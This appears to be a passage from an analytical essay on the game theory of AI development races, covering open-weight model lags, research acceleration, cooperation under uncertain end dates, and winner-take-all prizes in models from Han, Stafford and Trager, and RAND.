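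Capabilities also spread quickly to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. The lag varies by task, and was about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

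A lag in months can also hide how far ahead the frontier is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a different index and measures each open model's lag from the release of the first closed model that scored as high. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had reached 60 by the time GLM-5.2 came out.

If such lags measured how long a betrayal would go unanswered, cooperation would look fairly secure, because with one-month rounds and a δ of 0.9, the condition δᵏ ≥ 0.5 allows a lead of up to six months. But none of these leaders could use its lead on a test index to stop the others from training their next models, whereas the holder of a decisive strategic advantage could.

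The same lag in months may also come to mean a much larger gap in index points. Four months of progress now adds about 8 points. If progress became three times as fast and followers stayed four months behind, they would trail by 24 points. By comparison, only 16 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, from the much more recent Claude Opus 4.8.

Followers might also fall more than four months behind. They now learn from the products the leader sells and the research it publishes. A developer that kept its best system for internal use would deny them much of that help, and its lead would not show up in an index of released models. Today's short leads are good evidence of how fast AI spreads under present conditions, but a final stage would probably change them.

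### Whether the research loop sustains itself

How much faster progress could become depends partly on whether AI research can accelerate on its own. Cunningham and colleagues modeled this question. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability, so a developer can train a more capable model on the same hardware and use it to find further improvements. Diminishing returns slow this loop because researchers tend to find the easier improvements first.

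The outcome depends on how much a 1 per cent improvement in algorithmic efficiency raises the rate of new discoveries. If it raises that rate by less than 1 per cent, growth slows unless the developer adds researchers or chips. If it raises the rate by exactly 1 per cent, growth is steady and exponential. If it raises the rate by more than 1 per cent, the growth rate keeps rising, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration.

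To estimate whether AI has reached that point, they multiply three quantities and check whether the product exceeds 1:

- **The return to research.** They put this at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** A 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points on Epoch's index.
- **The effect of capability on research effort.** This is the least certain quantity. Given the other two, it must exceed 1/6.5, so each extra index point has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent.

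Cunningham and colleagues estimate that engineers' productivity rises by 9 per cent per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain, which works out to 9 per cent for each of the 16 points between the two Claude models. At 15 per cent per point, the gain would have been about ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself.

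They call this calibration very rough, and other figures in their paper can reverse the result. They list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year. Using that instead of threefold, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, below their estimate of 9. But research effort may also have grown faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold again. A twofold productivity gain, the top of the range in a survey of technical workers by the research organisation METR, would amount to only about 4 per cent per point. The effect of each point is also probably increasing, so an average since early 2025 may understate its present value.

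Acceleration could begin and then stop. Suppose training has two steps that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step came to take no computing power, overall efficiency would at most double. Shortages of chips, data or human judgement could also stop the acceleration. A leader would pull ahead while it lasted, but a follower could catch up once the leader stalled, so the stage would only have looked final.

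### Seeing the stage in advance

Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be hard to hide, because other states could monitor its energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers. Those states might learn that a project exists without learning how close it is to a decisive result. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capability the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of it are imprecise and often misleading.

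The best evidence of a final stage may be available to only one company. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running models for their own research, which is one of the numbers needed to measure the feedback loop. A company could therefore see its own research accelerate, and recognise the final stage, before its rivals did.

Uncertainty about a rival's progress can start a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if one country races to deny its rival a decisive advantage, the rival may conclude that it must race too. The prediction of a race would then come true even if neither country could ever have gained a decisive advantage.

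A slow approach to the final stage would make it easier to recognise, but would also give the likely loser time to copy, steal or sabotage. A sudden leap would leave the loser less time to respond, but with less warning, rivals would also find it harder to reason backward from the final stage. Defection is therefore most likely to go unpunished in a final stage whose date rivals are least likely to know beforehand. Rivals might still be convinced that this stage was coming, but they would have to estimate in each round how likely it was to be the last.

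## When nobody knows which round is the last

Developers who don't know which round is the last can still judge how likely it is that they are in it now. The hazard is the chance that the final stage arrives in a given round if it has not arrived already. The effect on cooperation depends on how developers expect the hazard to change and whether they have the same information about it.

### A constant hazard

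Suppose every round has a 10 per cent chance of being the last, however many rounds have gone before. The developers then have no known last round to reason backward from, and the 0.9 probability of continuing works like extra discounting in an endless game. If they are perfectly patient, they can sustain restraint as long as each round's chance of being the last is no more than 50 per cent.

Stating the same condition in terms of expected future rounds makes it easier to use when the hazard changes. A developer that breaks the restraint gains 2 at once but then loses 2 in each later round that would otherwise have been cooperative, because it gets 1 instead of 3. Restraint is therefore worthwhile only if the developer expects at least one further round of cooperation on average. At a constant hazard of 10 per cent, a patient developer expects nine such rounds.

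This remains true if both developers recognise the final stage as soon as it begins. They will defect in it and get 1 each, whatever they did before, so neither has a reason to defect sooner. Cooperation unravels only if they know in advance when the final stage will begin. If both developers learned from a public announcement that it was five rounds away, they would stop cooperating immediately. A surprise announcement would not affect the rounds before it, though.

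### A latest possible date

Now suppose both developers know that the game will end in one of rounds 1 to 10, each equally likely. After round 1, the chance of another round is 9/10. It falls to 5/6 after round 5, 1/2 after round 9 and 0 after round 10.

If the game reaches round 10, both developers defect. In round 9 they have an even chance of playing again, but both would defect in round 10, so neither loses any future cooperation by defecting now. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1. In round 1 each developer expects 4.5 more rounds, far more than the one it needs to make cooperating worthwhile, but it expects no cooperation in any of them.

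A game with this uniform distribution lasts 5.5 rounds on average. So does a game with a constant chance of about 18 per cent of ending after each round, but in that game patient developers can sustain restraint for as long as play continues. The average length of a contest is therefore not enough to predict whether rivals can cooperate in it.

Strictly, the argument applies no matter how distant the latest possible final round is. Suppose the game has a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round and must stop at round 1,000 if it gets that far. The chance of reaching that round is less than one in a trillion trillion trillion, yet backward induction still implies defection in round 1. Real developers would be unlikely to give up profitable cooperation because of a round they will almost certainly never play.

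If a contest must end within a year, checking weekly instead of monthly does not stop cooperation from unraveling. But Benoît and Krishna show that frequent moves make cooperation easier when players have some credible threat at the end of the game. If betrayal gains a developer 2 over a year, it gains only about 0.17 over a month and 0.04 over a week. A threat of any fixed size will exceed the gain if rivals can respond quickly enough. A decisive final stage would be harder to divide this way if a single brief betrayal could win it.

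### A hazard that keeps rising

The final stage might become more likely in each round as AI improves, even with no date by which it must come. Suppose the chance of another round falls toward zero and each developer can only cooperate or defect. Eventually that chance becomes too small for any threat of future punishment to outweigh the gain from defecting. Both developers will defect from that point on, and they can reason backward from it as they would from a known last round.

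If the continuation probability falls toward a limit above zero, whether the players can cooperate depends on the payoffs. In an example of Benoît and Krishna's, the probability falls toward one half without reaching it. Mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 0 and cooperating alone pays −3. If defecting alone pays 5, constant defection is the only equilibrium, however slowly the probability falls, because it eventually drops below the grim trigger threshold of 0.6. If defecting alone pays 4, the threshold is 0.5 and the players can cooperate, because the probability never drops that low. Adding 1 to every payoff in the second case gives T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, as in the AI example, with S at −2.

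With S at 0, the developers could have something to lose even when the continuation probability was below one half. They could take turns hurrying while the other held back, so that each got 0 in one round and 5 in the next. This beats getting 1 in every round if the continuation probability is at least one quarter. Taking turns is a poor substitute for joint restraint, but the threat of losing it could support restraint in earlier rounds, when the game was more likely to continue.

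Arribas and Urbano (2000), in *Repeated Games with Probabilistic Horizon*, worked out when players with a fixed list of actions can cooperate. They divided the probability that the game ends in a given round by the probability that it ends in the round before. If each round, once reached, has a 10 per cent chance of being the last, this ratio is always 0.9. If the ratio falls to zero as the rounds go on, cooperation is impossible.

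A forecast shaped like a bell curve has this property because its tail thins out faster and faster, so in theory cooperation unravels. But if a developer's forecast has a standard deviation of three years and each round lasts a month, the chance of another round would not fall below one half until about 75 years after the centre of the curve. As with the thousand-round limit, the theoretical result depends on a remote possibility that would hardly enter a real developer's decisions.

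### Restraint in degrees

The result can change if developers can choose how much restraint to show. To see why, let x be a developer's restraint, from 0 for none to 1 for full restraint, and let its payoff be

1 + 4 × (rival's restraint) − 2 × (own restraint)².

Each developer gets 3 (R) if both show full restraint and 1 (P) if neither shows any. If one shows full restraint and the other shows none, the unrestrained developer gets 5 (T) and the restrained one gets −1 (S). Only S differs from its usual value.

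Suppose both developers agree on restraint x. A developer that cheats gains 2x² in the present round, and its payoff from cheating exceeds its payoff under punishment by 4x. Cooperation then requires a continuation probability of at least 2x²/(4x), or x/2. That is 0.5 for full restraint, 0.25 for half restraint and 0.05 for a tenth of full restraint. A small restraint lowers a developer's own payoff very little but still helps its rival, so even a slim chance of future cooperation can support it.

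Developers who expect the future to shrink can therefore reduce their restraint gradually. Suppose the chance of a second round is 1/2, the chance of a third after that is 1/4, the next is 1/8, and so on. If the developers had only two options, cooperation would unravel. With graded restraint, they can choose levels of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and so on. Cheating in round 1 gains 0.32 but gives up a 50 per cent chance of cooperation worth 0.72 in round 2, an expected loss of 0.36 before counting later rounds. The expected loss from cheating also exceeds the gain in every later round.

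Bernheim and Dasgupta (1995), in *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons*, found the condition that separates declines like this one from declines that destroy all cooperation. Their result covers games with a continuous range of actions, smooth payoffs and a single stage-game equilibrium that leaves room for everyone to do better. If δ₁, δ₂, δ₃ and so on are the successive continuation probabilities, some cooperation is possible exactly when the sum

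(ln δ₁)/2 + (ln δ₂)/4 + (ln δ₃)/8 + …

does not fall without limit.

The weights shrink because restraint in one round depends on restraint in the next. In the example, the gain from cheating grows with the square of today's restraint, while the loss is roughly proportional to tomorrow's restraint multiplied by the chance of reaching it. The most restraint that developers can sustain today is therefore roughly proportional to the square root of that product. The same calculation applies in every round, so a continuation probability five rounds away has its square root taken five times. Lowering that probability from 1 to one in a million would reduce the restraint possible today by only about a third.

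Most declines meet this condition, including the halving in the example above. A decline in which the continuation probability is squared every round, falling from 0.9 to 0.81, 0.66, 0.43, 0.19 and 0.03, does not meet it. Even the smallest restraint then unravels from the beginning, although the early rounds look safer than in the halving example.

Developers can adjust by degrees how much they spend on safety tests, how long they delay or how much computing power they hold back. Other choices are harder to adjust this way, such as whether to release a system that others could not recall. The cooperation that survives near a likely end may also be too little to matter. For example, a developer that cuts its testing from twenty days to two is still cooperating in the mathematical sense.

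### A hazard that fades

Developers may also doubt that a final stage will ever come. Suppose A and B give even odds to two possibilities: the final stage has a hazard of 0.4 in every round, or it will never arrive. The average hazard in round 1 is 0.2. A round without a final stage is more likely if none is coming, so each such round makes the developers more confident that none is. The average hazard falls to 0.15 after one of these rounds, 0.11 after two and about 0.03 after five. By then they see only a 7 per cent chance that a final stage will ever arrive.

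Cooperation can then survive even if the first round will probably be the last. Suppose the developers are 60 per cent sure that every round has a 90 per cent chance of being the last, and 40 per cent sure that there is no final stage. The chance of a second round is only 46 per cent, but if it comes, many more will probably follow. With a discount factor of 0.9, a developer expects the equivalent of about 3.7 further rounds, well above the one it needs to keep cooperating. If the chance of another round were always 46 per cent, it would be too low to sustain cooperation.

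If a decisive final stage requires a discovery that may not exist, years without that discovery are evidence that the stage won't come. But if it requires a steady accumulation of computing power and better algorithms, each year may bring it closer. Two developers with different views of what it requires could therefore watch the same progress and draw opposite conclusions about how much longer their interaction will last.

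The hazard could also rise and fall with the news. *Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024) describes a game, studied by Baye and Jansen, in which players see the current discount factor before each move. The players can cooperate when it is high and defect when it is low, without treating the lapse as a betrayal. They can get close to the full benefits of cooperation if very low values are rare enough. Two AI developers could likewise relax their restraint during a scare and resume it afterwards, provided both could see the scare. If only one saw it, the other would have trouble telling a lapse from cheating.

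### When rivals know different things

So far, A and B have had the same information. Real developers would know more about their own progress than about their rival's, and this can sustain cooperation even if each has a good idea of when the game will end.

Abraham Neyman proved in *Cooperation in repeated games* (1999) that a very small gap in shared knowledge is enough to make cooperation possible. In his construction, the players always know the length of the game to within a fixed margin, and nearly always know it exactly. They also know that they both know it, and so on, for a number of layers equal to a small fraction of the number of rounds. If that fraction were 1 per cent, players facing 1,000 rounds would have ten layers of shared knowledge, but unraveling takes nearly a thousand. Their subgame-perfect equilibria can then come close to any payoffs that the folk theorem allows.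 In an earlier version, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, a margin of one round either way was enough, though only for the weaker Nash equilibrium.

*Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012) describes a simpler case. Each player privately receives a number. One player's number is the true length of the game and the other's is five too low, but neither player knows which it has. Suppose the game will last 15 rounds, A receives 10 and B receives 15, and each thinks its own number is equally likely to be right or too low.

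When the game continues past round 10, A learns that it will end at round 15. B still thinks it might last until round 20. B is willing to cooperate in round 15 because it loses only 1 by doing so if the game is about to end, but gains 10 in total if five more rounds follow. A can then defect and get 5 in the last round instead of 1, but only if it has not already defected against B. If A defected in round 14, it would gain 2 in that round but lose 4 in round 15. Both therefore cooperate through round 14, and only A defects in round 15.

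Constant defection is also an equilibrium in this game. Private information can sustain cooperation only while no latest possible end date is common knowledge. If both players knew the largest number that anyone could receive, they would have such a date, and cooperation would unravel again.

Salmi studied a case closer to rivals who each know their own plans. Each of two players privately learns when it will have to leave, and the game ends when the first one leaves. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff and raises its rival's by a larger amount. With a loss of 2, a gain of 4 and 1 added to every payoff, T, R and P have their usual values of 5, 3 and 1, and S is −1.

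If the two departure dates are independent, simple trigger strategies sustain cooperation under exactly the same condition as if neither player knew its own date. A player entering its second-to-last round still has a reason to cooperate, because it can earn one more round of cooperation from its rival, who will probably be able to stay longer and expects the relationship to continue. In the final round, the departing player defects and the other cooperates.

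This reasoning weakens if the dates are likely to coincide, because a player near its own deadline suspects that its rival is near the same one. With a cost of 2 and a benefit of 4, the simple strategies fail once the chance that the dates are the same by design reaches one third. Salmi's main result is that cooperation can still survive almost any correlation short of certainty. The players cooperate for a long time, then begin to choose at random as their deadlines approach. Each time a player cooperates during this phase, it becomes more likely that its deadline is later, which gives its rival a reason to continue. As the hazard per round approaches zero, average payoffs approach those of full cooperation.

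Salmi notes that the same analysis applies when players receive private signals about a common end. For AI developers, the common end would be the final stage, and each developer's research results would be its signals. A public forecast that everyone trusted could then do more damage to cooperation than private suspicions of the same date. Rivals need to see each other's conduct to punish a betrayal, but the inspections that allow this might also make it common knowledge how near the end is.

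Private knowledge also lets one side exploit a rival that is still cooperating at the end, as A does in the 15-round game and the departing player does in Salmi's model. The rival's loss has little effect on its average over a long series of equal rounds, but in AI development the last round could be worth more than all the others together.

### From forecasts to hazards

Forecasts of AI progress give a rough sense of how large the hazard might be. Forecasters often give a median, the date by which they think an event has a 50% chance of happening. If the hazard is constant and the median is m months away, the monthly hazard is 1 − 2^(−1/m).

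The forecasts themselves have changed quickly. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term refers to the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A later update from the project shortened the group's timelines slightly.

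In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues made a larger change to their forecasts. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" sometime in 2027, meaning a system that would lead a company to rely on AI researchers alone rather than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given such a system a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

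The change followed METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by a rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, but they thought these were very unlikely to undermine their main conclusions.

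If the superhuman researcher is likely to arrive in 2027, the median arrival date is at most about 14 months after the forecasters' post. The table compares that limit with medians of 18 months and 24 years. The hazards come from a simple conversion made for this comparison, which treats each hazard as constant, and were not published by the forecasters. The last two columns show the longest detection lag at which developers could still sustain restraint, given the usual payoffs.

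| Median wait | Hazard per month | Hazard per year | Longest lag, no discounting | Longest lag, yearly discount factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 4.8% | 45% | 14 months | 12 months |
| 18 months | 3.8% | 37% | 18 months | 15 months |
| 24 years | 0.24% | 2.8% | 24 years | 5 years |

Without discounting, restraint requires at least an even chance that a rival can discover and answer a betrayal before the final stage arrives. The longest lag that allows restraint therefore equals the median wait for the final stage. If that median were 14 months and developers could detect and answer a betrayal within three, the continuation probability (the chance that the final stage does not arrive during the lag) would be 0.86, so the risk of its arrival would not by itself stop them from cooperating. If the median were 24 years, ordinary impatience would matter much more than the final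 stage.

These limits are generous because they show only when restraint is possible. With a ten-month lag and a 14-month median, the continuation probability is 0.61, and a developer would need to be about 47 per cent sure that its rival was playing grim trigger before restraint was worth trying. A larger temptation to defect also shortens the longest permissible lag. If T rose from 5 to 9 in every round, that lag would fall to just under six months for a 14-month median.

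The hazard is unlikely to be constant in practice. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the final stage will arrive in 2027, spread evenly over the year, and that it might otherwise be decades away. The monthly hazard would rise from 5 per cent in January to 11 per cent in December and then drop sharply. Even at the start of October, the chance of getting through a three-month lag without the final stage arriving would be 73 per cent. If the developers were instead certain that the final stage would come by the end of 2027, and each knew that the other was certain, they would have a latest possible date and cooperation would unravel.

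These forecasts are of AI that could replace a company's programmers or researchers, not of a decisive stage. Such an AI might speed up the company's progress enormously without giving it an advantage that rivals could never reverse. A developer that saw a one-in-three chance that such a system would immediately bring on a decisive stage would lower its estimate of the monthly hazard from 4.8 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. It might also expect the decisive stage to come later, or not at all.

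Lifland and colleagues also assumed in their forecast that there would be no substantial deliberate slowdown, but an effective agreement on pacing would be one. By delaying the final stage, it would lower the chance that any given round is the last and give developers more future cooperation to lose. If developers instead raced because they expected the final stage soon, they would bring it closer and leave less time to punish a betrayal.

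## How a winner-take-all prize changes the calculation

In the examples so far, the final stage had no special value. Both developers defected in it and got 1 each, whatever they had done earlier. A decisive stage would be worth far more to its winner, and a developer that reached it slightly ahead of its rival would be more likely to win. Betrayal could then improve a developer's chance of winning as well as bring an immediate reward, because the final stage might arrive before the rival could respond. A large enough prize can therefore break cooperation even when nobody knows when the final stage will come.

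### What a one-round lead is worth

Let the prize, V, be what the winner of the final stage gains over the loser. If developers A and B enter that stage tied, each has an even chance of winning. If A abandons restraint in the round just before, while B maintains it, A's chance rises to 0.5 + d. If the final stage doesn't come next, B starts hurrying too, and A's lead disappears.

Let b be the discount factor and h the chance that the final stage comes immediately after the current round. The factor δ, which combines patience with the chance of another ordinary round, is then b(1 − h).

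A gains T − R at once by defecting, plus an expected bhdV from its better chance at the prize. But it loses R − P in every later round before the final stage, which is worth δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) today. Restraint pays at least as well as betrayal when

δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) ≥ (T − R) + bhdV.

Without the last term, this is the familiar condition for grim trigger. The prize in effect raises the temptation payoff from T to T + bhdV. Its size has no effect on its own, because a developer that keeps to the restraint also has an even chance of winning. If a brief betrayal did not improve a developer's odds, even an immense prize would add no temptation.

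Suppose b is 0.99, d is 0.2 and the hazard is 5 per cent per round. Future cooperation is worth 31.6 to each developer. Subtracting the immediate gain of 2 leaves 29.6 to outweigh the value of the lead. Each unit of prize adds 0.0099 to the lead's value, so the largest prize compatible with steady restraint is about 2,990. If the hazard is 20 per cent, future cooperation is worth 7.6, each unit of prize adds 0.0396, and the largest prize is about 142.

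The hazard is four times as high, and the largest tolerable prize is 21 times smaller. A higher hazard shortens the future that a betrayer gives up and makes the betrayer's lead more likely to count. For patient developers and small hazards, the largest tolerable prize is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the hazard.

Mutual restraint is worth 2 more per round than mutual haste. If a round lasts a month, a prize of 2,990 therefore equals the benefit of about 125 years of restraint, and a prize of 142 equals the benefit of about six years. A developer could easily value a lasting advantage over every rival at more than six years of restraint, and one that expected world domination might value that at more than 125 years.

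Smaller prizes still make cooperation harder to start. Suppose a developer must choose once between grim trigger and constant haste, at a hazard of 5 per cent. With no prize, it should choose grim trigger if it thinks there is at least a 3 per cent chance that its rival is doing the same. With a prize of 1,000, that threshold rises to 36 per cent, because the prize increases both the gain from exploiting a trusting rival and the loss from being exploited.

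The condition assumes that the odds are even unless one side has just defected alone. If A expected to win an open race 55 per cent of the time, perhaps because it had more computing power, the punishment would deter it less. At a hazard of 5 per cent, A would keep to the restraint only for prizes up to about 600. B would have more reason to want restraint, because its odds in an open race would be worse, but it can't keep the arrangement going alone.

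Faster detection helps a great deal. If developers could check on each other twice as often, a betrayer would have half as long to build a lead, and the final stage would be about half as likely to arrive before the rival responded. If the immediate gain and d also halve, the largest prize at the original 5 per cent hazard rises from about 2,990 to about 12,300.

Backward induction can also apply again if the hazard rises over time. With a prize of 1,000, steady restraint is possible only while the hazard is below about 8.6 per cent per round. If both developers know the round in which the hazard will rise above that level for good, and expect to race from then on, restraint unravels from that round back to the first, even though nobody knows when the final stage will come.

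### A lead that outlasts the betrayal

A lead might survive after the rival starts hurrying too. If it lasts k rounds, it helps the betrayer whenever the final stage arrives within that time, and the last term of the condition becomes bhdV(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ). The table shows the largest prize compatible with steady restraint, with b and d as before. It counts only the lead's effect on the final stage, not any extra profits the leader makes in the meantime.

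| Hazard per round | Lead lasts one round | Lead lasts five rounds | Lead never fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48,700 | 10,100 | 970 |
| 5% | 2,990 | 670 | 178 |
| 10% | 725 | 180 | 79 |
| 20% | 142 | 43 | 29 |

If a lead lasts one round, a developer gains only if it happens to defect just before the final stage, so not knowing when that stage will come protects cooperation. A permanent lead removes most of that protection, because a developer that defects will still be ahead whenever the stage comes. For a perfectly patient developer, the lead is worth dV at any hazard above zero, so the hazard matters only because it determines how many rounds of cooperation the defector gives up.

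A lasting lead can also weaken the punishment, an effect the table leaves out. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022, preliminary draft) models a race in which each side's knowledge accumulates from one period to the next. A leader offers to pay a follower to stay out of the race. Once the leader is far enough ahead, the follower could no longer race effectively, so the leader has no reason to keep paying. The follower foresees this and refuses the deal at the start.

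The backward induction starts from the point at which a threat stops working, which could come long before the final stage. In Stafford and Trager's model, when the rewards for being first are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. They propose that the leader share some of its discoveries to keep the follower close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks its word.

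*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a race for AGI with a nuclear standoff, where retaliation can grow along with the stakes. Suppose a first strike costs I, wins a prize if it destroys the rival's arsenal, which happens with probability π, and otherwise brings damage D in return. The attacker breaks even when the prize equals

(I + (1 − π)D)/π.

If I is 10, D is 1,000 and a strike has an even chance of success, the prize must exceed 1,020 to justify an attack. If the chance of success is 10 per cent, the prize must exceed 9,100. The paper assumes that the winner of an AGI race would dominate the loser so completely that the loser could not strike back, so no damage from retaliation would offset the prize.

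### Han's race to a finish line

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race that ends when a developer completes a fixed number of steps, W. In the main example, the first developer to finish wins 10,000, and two that finish together split it. A safe developer completes one step per round and pays 1 for precautions. An unsafe developer completes 1.5 steps and pays nothing. Each round, the two developers also share 4 in market revenue in proportion to their speed.

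A developer that skips safety precautions to move faster takes two risks. If it is caught, it earns nothing that round. It may also suffer a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned, and the probability of this rises in proportion to how often it skipped precautions.

Leaving aside the prize and both risks, a developer gets 2.4 per round if it alone is unsafe, 2 if both developers are unsafe, 1 if both are safe and 0.6 if it alone is safe. This is Deadlock again, so only the risks can make mutual safety the better outcome.

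When W is 100, the prize matters far more than the revenue from each round. Han and colleagues call this the early regime, because developers can reach the finish soon. Suppose a developer that is always unsafe has a 60 per cent chance of disaster, and nobody finds it out before then. Averaged over the race, the payoffs per round are:

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 51 | 0.6 |
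| Always unsafe | 61 | 31 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma almost entirely because of the prize. If both developers are safe, each wins half of the prize over 100 rounds, which adds 50 per round to its payoff. An unsafe developer facing a safe one wins the whole prize in two thirds of the time, which adds 150 per round, or 60 after accounting for the risk of disaster.

To predict behavior, Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players who tend to copy whichever strategy is doing well. Each player is always safe, always unsafe or conditionally safe, which means playing tit for tat. The outcome in the early regime depends mainly on the risk of disaster and on the speed advantage s, here 1.5:

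- **Risk below 1 − 1/s, or 33 per cent.** Haste spreads through the population, and the players do better on average than they would if everyone were safe.
- **Risk between 33 and 78 per cent.** Everyone would do better with mutual safety, but haste still spreads.
- **Risk above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 per cent.** Safety spreads and is also better for everyone.

The threat of retaliation does not change these boundaries. A conditionally safe player that meets an unsafe one falls behind in the first round. It then hurries too, but only as fast as its rival, so it never catches up and wins none of the prize. In terms of the prize-and-lead condition, one round of betrayal gives the rival a permanent lead and, barring disaster, certain victory. Retaliating raises the conditionally safe player's average payoff from 0.6 to about 2 per round, while its rival still gets about 60.

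In the late regime, W is a million and the prize adds only 0.005 per round to the payoff of each of two safe developers. Retaliation can now take away most of what an unsafe developer hopes to gain, so conditional safety, which achieves nothing in a short race for a large prize, is highly effective in a long race where each round's revenue matters more. If unsafe developers are never found out, imitation favors unconditional safety over unsafe development only when the risk of disaster exceeds about 64 per cent, but it favors conditional safety when the risk exceeds 25 per cent. When unsafe developers are very likely to be found out, unconditional safety does better than conditional safety.

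With these payoffs, developers earn more on average when they all rush than when they all act safely, provided the risk is below 50 per cent. When the risk is between 25 and 50 per cent, the threat of retaliation can therefore make them act more safely than is most profitable. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should sometimes encourage risk-taking in the late regime. But they measure social welfare by the players' average payoff, so their conclusion does not account for harm to anyone outside the race.

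With five developers instead of two, the risk needed for safety to spread in the early regime rises from 78 to 94 per cent, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer, and that developer takes the prize. The risk above which mutual safety is better for everyone stays at 33 per cent.

The pattern of competition can reduce unsafe play. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues simulated the same race on networks. Arranging the players in a grid, where each competes with four neighbors, made little difference. Unsafe play became much less common in networks where a few players had many connections and most had few, in both the early and the late regime. Each player was either always safe or always unsafe, so this effect does not depend on retaliation.

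In the early regime of Han's race, the result comes from the prize and the speed advantage. The race has a fixed finish line, but backward induction has no effect because the players do not plan ahead or change strategy near the end. Impatience has no effect either, because they do not discount later rounds. Stafford and Trager object that Han's approach leaves out strategic choice altogether.

Players who could plan ahead would probably behave less safely near the finish. Suppose two developers have been safe for 99 of 100 rounds, and one hurries in the last. It finishes first and wins 10,000 instead of 5,000. Because it skipped precautions in only one round, its chance of disaster is 0.6 per cent, which lowers its expected winnings by about 60. A rival that expected this would want to hurry a round earlier. The model rules out such late changes in behaviour, so it may make safety look more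 stable than it would be if developers knew when the race would end.

### RAND's models of a race between states

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modeled two countries that each choose between developing AI at a baseline pace and accelerating while neglecting risk. Exactly one country develops AGI first, and it gets a larger payoff than the other. The difference corresponds to V. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, its chance rises above one half by an amount that corresponds to d. If AGI arrives while either is accelerating, both countries incur a loss, c.

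In the one-shot version, a country that accelerates against a slower rival gains dV and loses c, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma when dV > c. With a prize (V) of 142 and a d of 0.2, this holds for any shared cost (c) below 28.4. If the cost is higher, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium even without later rounds. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes the same point about the risk of losing control of AI.

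Abraham and colleagues mention backward induction from a known last round but set that case aside, because AGI would end the game and nobody knows when it will arrive. In their main repeated model, AGI has the same chance of arriving in every round. In each round before it arrives, the countries receive returns from ordinary AI progress, which serve as the payoffs T, R, P and S.

If the countries play grim trigger, restraint holds when

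c + (1 − h)(R − P)/h > hdV + (1 − h)(T − P).

Abraham and colleagues' model has almost the same structure as the prize-and-lead condition. With the usual payoffs, a d of 0.2 and no shared cost, the largest tolerable prize is 3,420 at a hazard of 5 per cent and 120 at 20 per cent, compared with 2,990 and 142 above. The figures differ partly because their model has no separate discount factor. AGI can also arrive in the same round as the betrayal, so the betrayer may win before its rival can respond.

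The threat of retaliation also makes restraint easier to sustain in the model. In another version, each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives, so none can retaliate. At a hazard of 5 per cent, restraint is an equilibrium in that version only if the shared cost exceeds dV by more than 38. With grim trigger and a modest prize, restraint can be an equilibrium with no shared cost.

The prize and the hazard together break cooperation here, even without backward induction or separate impatience. As the hazard approaches zero, cooperation becomes possible for any fixed prize, provided that mutual restraint brings higher interim returns than mutual acceleration. That condition fails if both countries earn more in the interim by developing faster, as the players in Han's race do before the risks are counted. Only the shared cost could then support restraint.

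Abraham and colleagues' model keeps the chance of AGI fixed, though they acknowledge that it may change as knowledge accumulates. This matters for a country deciding now, because a prize that is compatible with cooperation at today's chance of AGI may not be if that chance changes. They also assume that both countries have the same information and assess the risks and benefits in the same way.

A second RAND study reaches a gloomier conclusion about repeated play. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. According to the abstract, each addition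 makes competition fiercer and the situation less stable.

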